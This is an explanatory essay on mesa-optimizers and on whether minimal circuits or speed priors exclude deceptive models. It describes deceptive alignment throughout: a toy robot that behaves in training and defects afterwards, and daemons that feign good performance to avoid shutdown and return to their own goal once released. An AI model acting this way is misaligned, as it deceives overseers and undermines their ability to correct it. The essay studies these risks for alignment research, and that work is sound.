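# Minimal circuits and mesa-optimizers: can a limit on computation rule out deceptive models?

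## What is a mesa-optimizer, and why might the smallest circuit exclude one?

A mesa-optimizer is a program produced by machine learning that itself runs a search, going through possible outputs or plans and picking the ones that score well on its own objective. AI safety researchers worry about mesa-optimizers because this inner objective can differ from the one that training rewarded, and a program with the wrong objective might still behave well throughout training. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a tight enough limit on computation would rule out such a program, and in particular whether the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem could ever be one. He suspected that it could not, because scheming takes computation and the smallest circuit has no room for unnecessary computation.

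### Training as a search over programs

To train a neural network, engineers choose an architecture, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters, and a score, such as the share of images that the network labels correctly. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the score. Each setting of the parameters is a different program, so instead of writing the program themselves, engineers use training to search an enormous space of programs for one that does well on the training examples.

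Many programs in that space score equally well, so which one the search finds depends on its tendency to favor some kinds of program over others. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias or a prior. A simplicity prior favors programs with short descriptions, however long they take to run, while a speed prior favors programs that use little computation. Much of the debate about minimal circuits is about which programs each prior would select.

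The standard terms for what the search might find come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a table that stored every move a chess program would make would play the same chess as the program without being an optimizer.

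Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the score it optimizes the base objective. If the learned program is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it searches with is the mesa-objective. Older posts call a mesa-optimizer a "daemon". The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, rather than a separate agent inside it, and a network counts as one if the algorithm it runs is a search.

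Why would training produce such a thing? Tic-tac-toe gives it no reason to, because a few fixed rules play the game perfectly. Chess has too many positions for that, and a program that looks ahead from the position in front of it gets by with far less preparation. Hubinger and colleagues put the trade-off into a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each time a search halves the space of options. Suppose the task comes in N different instances, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has P bits to spend. Building a program that can itself apply x bits of search to whatever instance it meets costs f(x) of them. The remainder, P − f(x), has to cover all N instances, so each instance receives

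(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the base optimizer picks the x that makes this largest. One more bit of inner search is worth buying as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. With a handful of instances it rarely is. With a great many it nearly always is, and the learned program ends up doing most of the searching. The model rests on simplifications that its inventors themselves call questionable. But it does show where a limit on computation would bite, because x has a ceiling: a program can only search as much as its running time allows.

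### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to yield good scores in training, not one that a person wrote, and several different objectives may have yielded the same scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

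An agent like that fails by accident, and a wider range of training mazes would probably expose it. Deceptive alignment is harder to expose. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has a model of the base objective and performs well on it as a means to its own, different objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The mesa-optimizer's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, so that being modified could interfere with achieving it. The mesa-optimizer must be able to model that training is selecting it for a particular objective. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

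Their example is a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the robot's parameters are updated only after the first two. If it visits B in either of those runs, the update makes it go to A in every later run. If the robot knows all this, it can work out that going to B straight away would give it only one visit in total, while going to A twice and then to B would give it three. So it goes to A during training and to B afterward. From here on, a "deceptive model" means one that performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal, which it would pursue under other conditions.

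The example relies on many assumptions, most importantly that the robot knows the schedule. It shows that deception can be the best policy for a program with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a program with that goal and that knowledge.

### What a penalty on running time would do

If search at run time is what makes a program a mesa-optimizer, one way to discourage mesa-optimizers is to penalize computation at run time. Hubinger and colleagues think of mesa-optimization as delegation, in which the base optimizer leaves the learned program to work things out at run time instead of preparing useful rules of thumb in advance. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on description length to favour them, since instructions for a search are often much shorter than a list of everything the search would find. In their maze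 example, a general maze-solver takes less space to write out than every turn through one long maze, so a strong enough preference for brevity could yield a program that solves all mazes even though it trained on only one. They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that no circuit that is minimal in size or in depth for a given problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

Time penalties also seem to disfavor deception in particular. A deceptive model has to do the task while also learning about the base objective and watching for good opportunities to defect, which leaves less of a fixed computation budget for the task itself. A program that has the base objective as its own goal doesn't have this overhead.

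Hubinger and colleagues do not know how large the overhead is. They think it plausible that, on a complex task, spotting a chance to defect takes little computation compared with the task itself, in which case a mild penalty would have little effect. They add that gradient descent could get stuck with the overhead even when a program that uses less computation exists, if no path of small improvements leads to it.

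They also call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". Inferring from scratch what serves the base objective takes a lot of computation, and a program can avoid it by directly pursuing a proxy that is easier to compute. Their example is humans, who evolved to want food, company and freedom from pain rather than copies of their genes. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it saw any reason to avoid it. So a penalty on running time may make mesa-optimizers rarer while making those that do arise more likely to have the wrong objective. This is a problem for alignment generally, but it differs from deception because a program that pursues a proxy need not be hiding anything.

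These arguments are all theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, and they said in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer" that could be used to check whether a given network was one.

### Circuits, size and depth

Boolean circuits give a cleaner measure of computation than running time, which depends on the machine and on how one counts. A gate takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates in which the outputs of some gates feed the inputs of others until the circuit produces its final output. The network has no loops, so each gate computes only once. The circuit's size is its total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

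A minimal circuit is one with the fewest gates among all circuits that solve a given task to a given standard. For example, a circuit can report the majority of three votes, a, b and c, by checking each pair with an AND gate and combining the three results with two OR gates. This circuit has five gates, and its longest path runs through three of them, so its size is 5 and its depth is 3. A smaller circuit uses the fact that the majority is 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1 and at least one of a and b is. It needs an AND gate for a and b, an OR gate for a and b, an AND gate to combine that OR with c, and a final OR gate to combine the two AND results. Its depth is still 3, but its size is 4, the smallest possible using only AND and OR gates.

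The two circuits have different numbers of gates but give the same answer on all eight combinations of votes, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. People who study minimal circuits hope that counting gates would also distinguish an honest program from a deceptive one.

### The case against short programs

Interest in speed comes largely from a suspicion that selecting for short programs can favour goal-directed ones. A very short program can be a very powerful searcher, because description length does not count running time. "Try every plan and keep the best" takes a few lines of code however many plans there are. The Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction, takes the preference for short programs to an extreme. It considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops Christiano's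 argument that the shortest programs that predict some stream of data may include simulations of entire universes, with inhabitants who have goals and who notice that their behaviour influences somebody's predictions. Xu's rough estimate is that 10 to 1,000 bytes suffice to specify a universe that gives rise to such beings, while the observations behind any important decision contain something like a million bytes, so including goal-directed agents would add relatively little to a program's length.

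Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, reasons that the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably a powerful optimizer with a simple objective, and that the vast majority of simple objectives are not the intended one. Many of these optimizers would perform well in training because being selected would benefit them, for example by giving them a later chance to defect. The shortest program that performs well is therefore unlikely to be aligned. Xu argues that a program with a goal and the ability to reason needs no extra instructions to turn harmful later, so it need not be longer than one that only predicts well. It can arrive at the plan "predict well now, exploit it later" while it runs, which adds to its running time but not its length.

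This argument concerns a limiting case, and people who have studied it disagree about its strength. Hubinger warns that it does not straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning systems. Wyeth (2025), formerly a sceptic, accepts in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the argument about the Solomonoff prior is not obviously flawed. He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulated universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have computing power to spare, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. These doubts are about how often a preference for short programs would favour a schemer, and nobody in this exchange claims that such a preference protects against one.

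### Christiano's question

If schemers get selected because nothing limits how much they compute, then penalizing computation ought to help. Christiano (2018) explores this idea in *Open question*, a short post that he labelled "very informal". He describes someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and gets a daemon, an agent that predicts well because, for instance, it has realized that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions, the daemon may issue "predictions" that serve its own ends. Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for the Solomonoff prior, and he blamed "too much compute". He suspected that it disappears if one selects purely for computational efficiency, so that the fastest way to solve any particular problem involves no daemon.

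More precisely, the question is whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting Christiano's own behaviour to some level of accuracy, can be a daemon. His intuition was that if a circuit reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict.

This claim is narrower than the conjecture of Hubinger and colleagues, who cite his post for it. Their conjecture would rule out any inner search in a minimal circuit, while his intuition is only about agents with an ulterior reason for doing well. His intuition therefore allows a minimal chess circuit that searches through possible moves without such a reason.

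Christiano wrote that the question has little intrinsic importance because almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior. For example, many connections in a neural network share the same weights. Nobody trains a system by finding the smallest circuit. He still thought the question was worth studying because it resembles more important ones, and because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, which makes it a good place to develop better concepts. He also wanted a strong argument that alignment is solved, not just a method that seems to work in practice, so even not knowing whether daemons are a real problem concerned him.

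He thought it would be useful to prove the conjecture, and even more interesting to show that minimal circuits can be daemons. He also saw value in stating clearly what makes daemons worrying in general and showing that this worry does not apply to minimal circuits, even without proving that they are safe.

Proving the conjecture would require a precise measure of computation. Christiano's post switches freely between the "fastest" solution and the "smallest" circuit, but the number of gates, the depth of a circuit and the running time of a program are different quantities. The proof would also have to show that scheming always takes more computation by the chosen measure. A single ordinary problem would refute the conjecture if the solution that uses the least computation included a schemer.

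## What does it mean for a program to be the fastest?

The debate about minimal circuits uses four measures of speed or size: circuit size, circuit depth, and the average and maximum number of steps a program takes. The best program for a given task can be different under each measure. An argument that scheming requires extra gates may therefore not show that it requires extra steps, or vice versa.

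### Steps, gates and early exits

A program's running time is measured in steps, rather than by the size and depth used for circuits. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules that moves a head along a tape divided into cells. In each step the head reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves by one cell, and the machine may change its internal state. The maximum running time is the number of steps the machine takes on its slowest input, and the average running time is the mean number of steps over all inputs. Both require a fixed set of inputs, usually all inputs of a given length, because most machines take longer on longer inputs and so have no overall maximum.

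Suppose program A takes 100 steps on every input, while program B takes 10 steps on 99 inputs out of 100 and 1,000 steps on the remaining one. A has the lower maximum, but B has the lower average, about 20 steps. In a circuit, every gate computes on every input, so the average and maximum amounts of computation both equal the circuit's size. A circuit version of B would need gates for the quick route, gates for the slow route and gates to choose between them, and all of these would run every time.

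A limit on a program's maximum running time still allows scheming on easy inputs. If the hardest input takes 1,000 steps, the program can spend 900 extra steps on an input that needs only 100 without raising its maximum. An average includes those extra steps, but only in proportion to how often the program takes them, so 1,000 steps of scheming on one input in a million add a thousandth of a step. In a circuit, the gates that do the scheming add the same amount to its size however rarely their output matters.

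Minimizing a circuit's size can also lead to a different design than minimizing its depth. To add two numbers, a circuit can work from right to left and carry, as schoolchildren do. This takes few gates, but the last digit can't be computed until all the earlier ones are done. Computer chips often use adders that work out the carries in parallel, which takes more gates but makes the longest path much shorter.

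Circuits can also tie for smallest. For example, a circuit can compute the parity of 20 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) with 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The gates can form a chain of depth 19 or a tree of depth 5, and both circuits are minimal in size. A task generally has several smallest circuits, and a guarantee of safety would have to cover all of them.

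### One task on three machines

Even the number of steps depends on the machine. To check whether a string is a block of 0s followed by equally many 1s, a machine with one tape could cross off a 0, move over to cross off a 1, move back and repeat. A string of N symbols takes about N/2 round trips of about N steps each, so the total is on the order of N² steps.

A better method compares the two counts in binary. The machine first checks that no 0 comes after a 1. It then sweeps along the string to check that the total number of remaining symbols is even, which means the counts of 0s and 1s are both odd or both even. On the next sweep it crosses off every other 0 and every other 1, and then it repeats these two sweeps. With thirteen of each symbol, the counts fall from 13 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The pattern odd, even, odd, odd is 13 in binary (1101) read backwards, so two blocks that agree in every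 round must be equally long. The counts halve each round, so the method takes on the order of N log N steps, and no one-tape machine can beat that order.

With a second tape, the machine can do the task in on the order of N steps. It copies the 0s onto the second tape and crosses one off for each 1 it meets on the first. For a string of a million symbols, this takes a couple of passes, while the one-tape machine needs about twenty rounds. The gap can be wider for other tasks. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a reference machine with several work tapes, because a machine with one tape may be quadratically slower.

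A circuit for this task can be very simple because it has a fixed number of inputs. Among strings of 26 symbols, only thirteen 0s followed by thirteen 1s qualifies, so the smallest circuit compares its input with that string, which takes 25 two-input gates and no counting. Strings of 28 symbols need another circuit. A circuit for one length can therefore have the qualifying string built in, but a program that handles every length needs a method for recognizing such strings.

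The textbook method for turning any machine into a circuit uses a grid in which each row represents the tape at one step. If the machine runs for t steps, the grid needs t rows and about t columns. Each cell's contents depend only on a few cells in the row above, so a fixed number of gates can compute them, and the whole circuit has on the order of t² gates. In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced this to the order of t log t. They first rewrote the machine so that its heads follow the same path on every input, so the circuit needs gates only where a head will be. Both figures are upper limits, and as the example of 0s and 1s shows, the smallest circuit can be far smaller than a translation of the fastest machine.

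Complexity theorists can usually ignore these differences, because reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a problem that is tractable in one is tractable in the others. But the differences matter to someone who wants to select the single fastest program and rely on it being honest. If the overhead of scheming is a small fraction of the whole task, which Hubinger and colleagues thought plausible, then switching to a model in which some operations take three times as many steps, or log N times as many, could easily change whether the honest or the scheming program is faster. Which program is fastest also depends on input length. A program that takes N² steps is faster than one that takes 100N steps on inputs shorter than 100 symbols, and slower on longer ones.

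### What a lookup table costs

A lookup table, such as a table of stored chess moves, isn't an optimizer, although somebody could fill it with answers that a schemer worked out beforehand. If the fastest program were always a table, none of the fastest programs would be mesa-optimizers, so it matters how much computation a table needs.

A step count doesn't include the number of states a Turing machine has, so a machine that stores every answer in advance can be close to the fastest possible. It can keep track of what it has read by entering a different internal state for every possible beginning of the input. With about a million states, it can give the answer as soon as it has read a 20-bit input, whatever the function is. This takes about 20 steps, and any function that depends on all 20 bits needs about that many just to read the input.

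A circuit has to pay for every row of the table. Its basic part is a selector, which passes on one of two bits depending on the value of a third. The first input bit chooses between two half-tables, the second chooses between two quarter-tables, and so on, until the last bit chooses between two stored answers. For 20 input bits, this tree has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, selectors. Williams (2018), in *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them*, prices the construction for AND and OR gates, with NOT gates free. A selector takes three gates, and the last choice, between two stored answers, takes at most one. The number of gates S(n) for n input bits therefore satisfies

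S(n) = 2S(n − 1) + 3, with S(1) = 1,

which works out at 2^(n+1) − 3, or about 2.1 million gates for 20 bits. The tree is very shallow for its size, since its longest path runs through only 39 gates. A preference for low depth is thus much kinder to tables than a preference for low size.

A circuit can be much smaller when it uses the structure of the function, as parity shows. The parity of 20 inputs takes 19 XOR gates, which is the minimum because combining 20 inputs requires at least 19 two-input gates. Without XOR, three AND and OR gates can replace each XOR gate, for a total of 57 gates instead of 2.1 million. In general, Williams shows that giving up XOR and its negation makes the smallest circuit at most three times as large.

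The table can also shrink. If the tree stops after 17 bits, each of its 131,072 branches ends in some function of the last three bits. Only 256 such functions exist, so the circuit can build each one once and wire every branch to the right one. This takes fewer than 400,000 gates for any function of 20 bits. Oleg Lupanov used a more refined version of this sharing to show that on the order of 2^n/n gates are enough for every function of n bits.

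For almost all functions, nothing much better exists. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949 by counting. A function of 20 bits is a list of 2^20 answers, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions, and there aren't enough small circuits to go round. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, give a version with explicit constants. They allow all sixteen possible gates with two inputs, and they rewrite a circuit with s gates as a list of instructions, s of which apply a gate while another s + 1 fetch a bit. The list fits into

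(s + 1)(7 + log₂(n + s)) bits.

This number must reach 1,048,576 for every function of 20 bits to have a circuit. That happens at about 46,600 gates, so at least one function needs that many. Circuits with up to 46,000 gates can compute fewer than one in 2^14,000 of these functions.

People often quote the result as 2^n/n, which for 20 bits is about 52,000 gates. This is the leading term of a formula for large n, and 20 is not very large. Frandsen and Miltersen put the size of the hardest function between

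(2^n/n)(1 + (log n)/n − O(1/n)) and (2^n/n)(1 + 3(log n)/n + O(1/n)),

where O(1/n) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as some constant divided by n. Yamamoto, in *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size of the hardest Boolean functions*, later doubled the (log n)/n term in the lower bound. At n = 20, (log n)/n is about 0.22, so the corrections matter, and 52,000 is best read as a rough size.

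A random function has no circuit much smaller than a well-compressed table, so a preference for small circuits rules out tables only when the task has structure to exploit. Tasks that people care about generally do. Without structure they would need something close to a full table, which for 300 input bits would take more selectors than there are atoms in the observable universe. A table that covers only the training inputs is much smaller, and whether a circuit that learns can be smaller still across many tasks is a separate question.

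### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The phrase "speed prior" had an exact meaning before alignment researchers took it up. Schmidhuber introduced it in a technical report in 2000 and gave it a paper of its own in 2002. He meant it as a replacement for the Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute. His definition rests on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p whose length |p| is at most i bits, for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The prior probability of a string x is then

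S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−|p|),

where the inner sum covers the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the previous one and counts half as much.

Schmidhuber separately states the postulate behind the formula, that all the data no method can compute within time t should together have a probability at most inversely proportional to t. He assumes that a process with limited resources computed the data we observe. In a piece for Serious Science, he compares this to the files on a person's computer, most of which took microseconds to compute and very few of which took days.

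The formula hides a strong preference for short programs. A program that needs t steps first finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, give or take rounding, where its weight is about 2^(−|p|) · 2^(−|p|)/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor,

S(x) = Σₚ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the time that p takes to produce x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, but adding a single bit to its length divides its weight by four. A program that is ten bits shorter than its rival can run a million times longer and still draw level. Filan and colleagues propose a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), under which ten bits buy a factor of about a thousand.

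Over long stretches of data, speed does outweigh length, because a program's length is fixed while its running time grows with the amount of data it has to produce. If one program is slower than another by a factor that grows without limit, its share of the total weight goes to zero. Filan and colleagues show that this holds for both their variant and the original. If a schemer were slower by only a constant factor, its share would not go to zero in this way.

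Alignment researchers use "speed prior" more loosely, for a preference based on any measure of computation. Schmidhuber wanted, and found, a prior over data that a predictor could actually compute. Filan and colleagues show that computing it takes exponential time in general, and only polynomial time along a sequence that is itself computable in polynomial time. Alignment researchers instead want to pick one program for a task and hope that it has no computation left over for scheming. Schmidhuber's prior doesn't guarantee this, because it adds up the contributions of all programs that fit the data, and a program can make up for a much longer running time by being a few bits shorter. That is a concern if short programs tend to be schemers.

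### Why gates give a prior and steps do not

With circuits, one can drop the length term and weigh programs by speed alone. A prior has to spread a total probability of 1 over all the candidates, and this is possible because, for a given number of inputs, there are only finitely many circuits of each size. Halving the weight for each extra gate is not enough, since the number of circuits with s gates grows faster than 2^s. Frandsen and Miltersen's count gives a sufficient rate. If each circuit of size s gets a weight of 2^(−s) divided by the number of instruction lists for s gates, the total stays finite.

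Infinitely many Turing machines can share the same maximum running time, because one can add rules that a machine never uses, or a bigger table that it consults only on rare inputs, without changing that maximum. If a prior's weight depends on running time alone, each of these machines gets the same positive weight, and the total is infinite. A prior based on steps therefore needs a second term that penalizes length, such as 2^(−2|p|) in Schmidhuber's formula.

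Limiting the number of gates in a circuit limits both its computation and the length of its description, so circuit size needs no separate term for description length. The smallest circuit is therefore the winner under one particular mixture of simplicity and speed, in which stored information counts toward size even when the current input doesn't use it. Depth is closer to a pure measure of speed. As with size, there are finitely many circuits of each depth if we leave out gates that never affect the output. But a circuit of depth d can have up to 2^d − 1 gates, so the weights on circuits would have to fall extremely fast with depth to keep their sum finite.

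### Speed in a physical machine

None of these measures matches how quickly a real computer could run a program. Gate count leaves out the wires, and depth leaves out the extra time a signal needs to travel farther between gates. The realisable-speed prior, proposed in online discussions among alignment researchers, would instead favour programs that some physically possible machine could run quickly.

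The proposal's variants differ in how long it takes to fetch one item from a store of n items. If distance adds no time, a tree of selectors can fetch the item in about log n steps. If distance does add time, the fetch time grows in proportion to the distance to the farthest item, which scales as n^(1/2) on a flat chip and n^(1/3) in three dimensions. For a table of 2^20 answers, the logarithmic, square-root and cube-root variants give fetch times of 20, about 1,000 and about 100 units. The logarithmic variant behaves roughly like circuit depth. The cube-root variant is close to a measure of circuit size that also counts the length of each wire, while the square-root variant has no simple circuit equivalent.

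Selecting for realisable speed would often give a different result from selecting for circuit size. One intricate circuit with N − 1 gates is smaller by one gate than a pair of simpler circuits with N/2 gates each, but the pair tends to rank higher on realisable speed because its wires are shorter and easier to lay out. An extra gate would also be worth adding for realisable speed if it made a circuit ten times shallower. The human brain is similarly very wide but surprisingly shallow. Neurons fire so slowly compared with how fast people respond that there is time for only a short chain of them.

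The argument for the proposal is that such a prior might be better at breaking problems into parts, which its proponent calls an untested intuition. The prior would matter for deception only if scheming needed longer wires or deeper chains of reasoning than doing the same task honestly.

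## Is scheming always wasted computation?

If somebody could delete the scheming from a circuit and keep the part that does the task, then that circuit was not the smallest one for the task. This is the removal argument, and Christiano gave it in two forms. One form, replacement, swaps the schemer's reasoning about whether to perform well for the conclusion it always reaches:

1. Suppose that the smallest circuit for some task is a schemer.
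2. Some of its gates then work out whether performing well serves its goal.
3. On every input where its performance counts, they arrive at "yes".
4. Put a constant "yes" in place of their output. The circuit still gives the same answers on all these inputs.
5. The gates that did the reasoning no longer affect anything, so delete them. The new circuit is smaller and solves the task equally well, which contradicts step 1.

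The new circuit has also lost the ability to decide against performing well. The other form, extraction, starts from the useful work:

1. Suppose again that the smallest circuit is a schemer.
2. To perform well it has to solve the task, and some of its gates do this.
3. Those gates make up a circuit of their own, smaller than the whole.
4. Keep that circuit and throw away the rest. It solves the task with fewer gates, which contradicts step 1.

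Suppose a scheming circuit has a million gates, of which 600,000 model the world, 300,000 use that model to solve the task, 80,000 work out whether performing well serves the circuit's own goal, and 20,000 prepare other outputs for when it doesn't. Replacement and extraction give the same circuit here, because deleting the 100,000 scheming gates leaves the 900,000 working ones. If selection is for the smallest circuit, the size of the saving doesn't matter, since a schemer with even one unnecessary gate isn't the smallest. *Deception I ain't got time for that* makes a similar case for machine learning when training favours fast programs.

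### What the steps assume

Part of the replacement form is easy to prove. In a smallest circuit, no gate can have the same output on every input that counts, because replacing it with a constant would remove a gate without adding another. A schemer therefore can't be a smallest circuit if its decision to behave appears on a single wire that carries a 1 throughout training.

If a task specifies the correct output for every possible input, a circuit that solves it exactly cannot misbehave on any of them, whatever it computes internally. Schemers are dangerous only when the standard for solving the task doesn't cover some inputs or allows some errors. This happens, for example, when someone chooses a predictor because it was accurate in the past and then relies on it in the future.

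A schemer might also misbehave on some inputs that count. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter supposed that programs without a daemon reach 97% accuracy and that a daemon could reach 99%. The daemon might settle for 98%, which still beats the other programs, and use the remaining 1% of inputs for its own ends. Another commenter doubted that the daemon would take the risk. The removal argument holds either way, since a circuit with a constant "yes" would be both smaller and more accurate.

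But a schemer need not have such a wire. Suppose it considers many possible predictions and scores each one by how far it would advance some distant goal. Accurate predictions score best, because inaccurate ones would get the program replaced. The scores change from input to input, so no gate is constant, and deleting the goal would require another way to score predictions. Extraction may supply one, because the program has to estimate how accurate a prediction is to tell whether it will keep the program in use. A smaller circuit could stop at that estimate and choose the most accurate prediction.

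The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor explores this intuition in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*. She imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. They may supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' values. Taylor finds it odd that thinking about somebody who thinks about rockets could work better than thinking about rockets directly. Since the agent runs the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn every fact the aliens learn, and then ignore their advice and choose a design itself.

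Her counterexample uses a hash function, for which inputs that produce a particular kind of output can be found only by trial and error. A rocket design is a string of bits. It succeeds if its hash begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of the design itself is 1. The aliens know two successful designs, one treacherous and one not, and they hand over the treacherous one. The agent can check that the hash begins with 100 zeros, but it would need about 2^100 attempts to find a successful design on its own, so it accepts the aliens' design.

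For smallest circuits this difficulty disappears, because the removal argument only needs a smaller circuit to exist. A circuit with the honest design hard-coded exists whether or not anyone could find it, which is why Christiano regarded his question as an easy version of the problem. But a circuit with the treacherous design hard-coded is exactly as small. Neither circuit schemes, since each just outputs a fixed string, but one of them outputs the treacherous design, so selecting for size can remove the schemer and still leave the harmful answer.

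Showing that a smaller circuit without the scheming exists also doesn't provide a method for finding it. If a circuit's parts are tangled together or deliberately obfuscated, there may be no efficient way to remove the scheming, which rules out the most natural approach to a proof.

The argument that a smallest circuit omits a schemer's plans for after training also implies that it omits safeguards that training never exercises. For example, a program might have a check that shuts it down when a sensor fails. If no sensor fails on any input that counts, the check's output is constant, so no smallest circuit contains it.

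Taylor later came to expect that even a maximally efficient agent would contain daemons and use part of its resources to keep them in check. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she doubts that an ideal agent can always learn what its subagents know. She pictures the agent as a tree of subagents, each with a subgoal that could become corrupted. If every level of the tree uses 10% more resources for security, the increases multiply, and seven levels nearly double the total. Taylor suggests that it may be worth giving up some efficiency for better protection, but requiring the smallest circuit rules this out.

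The removal argument also applies to good goals. One commenter described a process that tries to predict accurately and to keep its calculations short, and pointed out that the same intuition would remove these aims too. On that view, a smallest circuit performs well without any motive, good or bad, for doing so.

### When the wrong goal is cheaper

Removing the scheming doesn't guarantee that what remains has the right goal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post. Christiano had blamed daemons on too much computation, and Dai replied that in human evolution the problem was too little computation. He was referring to the shortcut that Hubinger and colleagues later described, in which humans evolved to want things like food and friends because they lacked the brainpower to aim directly at having descendants.

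The smallest circuit that does as well as humans at leaving descendants, in some range of environments, would probably save gates by pursuing food and friends, as humans do, instead of pursuing descendants directly. In a different environment, it would keep pursuing them even if they no longer led to descendants.

Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. For an upstream daemon, pursuing its goal leads to the performance that training rewards, as eating leads to descendants. A downstream daemon, such as a deceptive model, performs well as a means to its goal. For example, it predicts well because good predictors survive, and it must survive to achieve its goal.

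Christiano thought his arguments could plausibly apply only to downstream daemons. A downstream daemon reasons backwards from Y to X, so it has to compute what X requires, and a designer could keep that computation and drop the rest. An upstream daemon gets good results without computing X, so it contains no solution to X to extract.

In the invented budget, suppose the solver uses its 300,000 gates to evaluate plans by a proxy that works well in training, and would need 450,000 to evaluate them by X itself. Removing the scheming leaves a circuit of 900,000 gates that still uses the proxy. A non-scheming circuit with the right goal would need 1,050,000 gates, more than the schemer had, so the smallest circuit has the wrong goal even though it doesn't scheme.

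Christiano had normally thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones, but also much easier to deal with. Developers can test an upstream daemon in a broad range of situations like the ones they care about. He thought they could realistically avoid a goal that leads a program to empower humans in training but disempower them in slightly different situations. He was optimistic partly because he thought a program that is roughly willing to accept correction will tend to become more willing, and partly because he planned to keep retraining it so that it never faces a drastic change all at once. Dai was less confident. He pointed out that even if a test reveals the wrong goal, developers may not know what to do next, and a less careful project may overtake them while they work it out.

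A downstream daemon is an adversary that looks for the first chance to defect without developers noticing. Wider testing helps less against it, because the change that matters is the program becoming powerful enough to seize control, and developers cannot safely reproduce that in a test.

The line between upstream and downstream daemons is blurry. Christiano admitted that he mixed the two concerns together in his own thinking, and a daemon might begin as one kind and become the other. Dai had noticed that documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, were mostly about upstream daemons. Christiano answered that people there usually describe daemons that start upstream and become downstream as they improve. Without that change, he thought, it would be hard to be so pessimistic about simply testing in more situations. One commenter described how this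 might happen. Training selects a program because its goal Y leads to X. As the program gets better at understanding its situation, it notices that its developers want X and infers that they would shut it down if they knew about Y. It then produces X in order to survive, passes every further test, and returns to Y once the developers release it.

There is little reason to expect a smallest circuit to contain the machinery for this change. When Y already leads to X, noticing what the developers want doesn't improve performance, so the gates for it are wasted. Noticing does help in training cases where Y does not lead to X, but a plain rule to do X in those cases helps just as much and needs no gates for working out who is watching. This argument is weaker if the program is a general reasoner, because it might work out what the developers want using gates it needs anyway.

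### Gates with more than one job

In the invented budget, each gate has only one job, but small circuits often reuse parts. A commenter on Christiano's post described a task that breaks up into instances of two problems, A and B, with up to n instances of A and up to m of B, but never both maxima at once. A design with n circuits for A and m for B will therefore always leave some unused. Suppose, for illustration, that n and m are both 10, the total never exceeds 12, and each specialized circuit takes 1,000 gates. The specialized design then takes 20,000 gates. Twelve general circuits that can each handle either problem would take 18,000 gates at 1,500 each, not counting the gates that route the instances.

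Suppose a program uses the same planner to work out how to do the task and how to protect its own goal. Removing the planner would also remove the program's ability to do the task. The only part that could be removed is the circuitry that runs the planner on the second problem and acts on the result, and this may be very small. It would still count against the scheming program in an exact search for the smallest circuit, but any looser preference for small circuits might barely penalize it.

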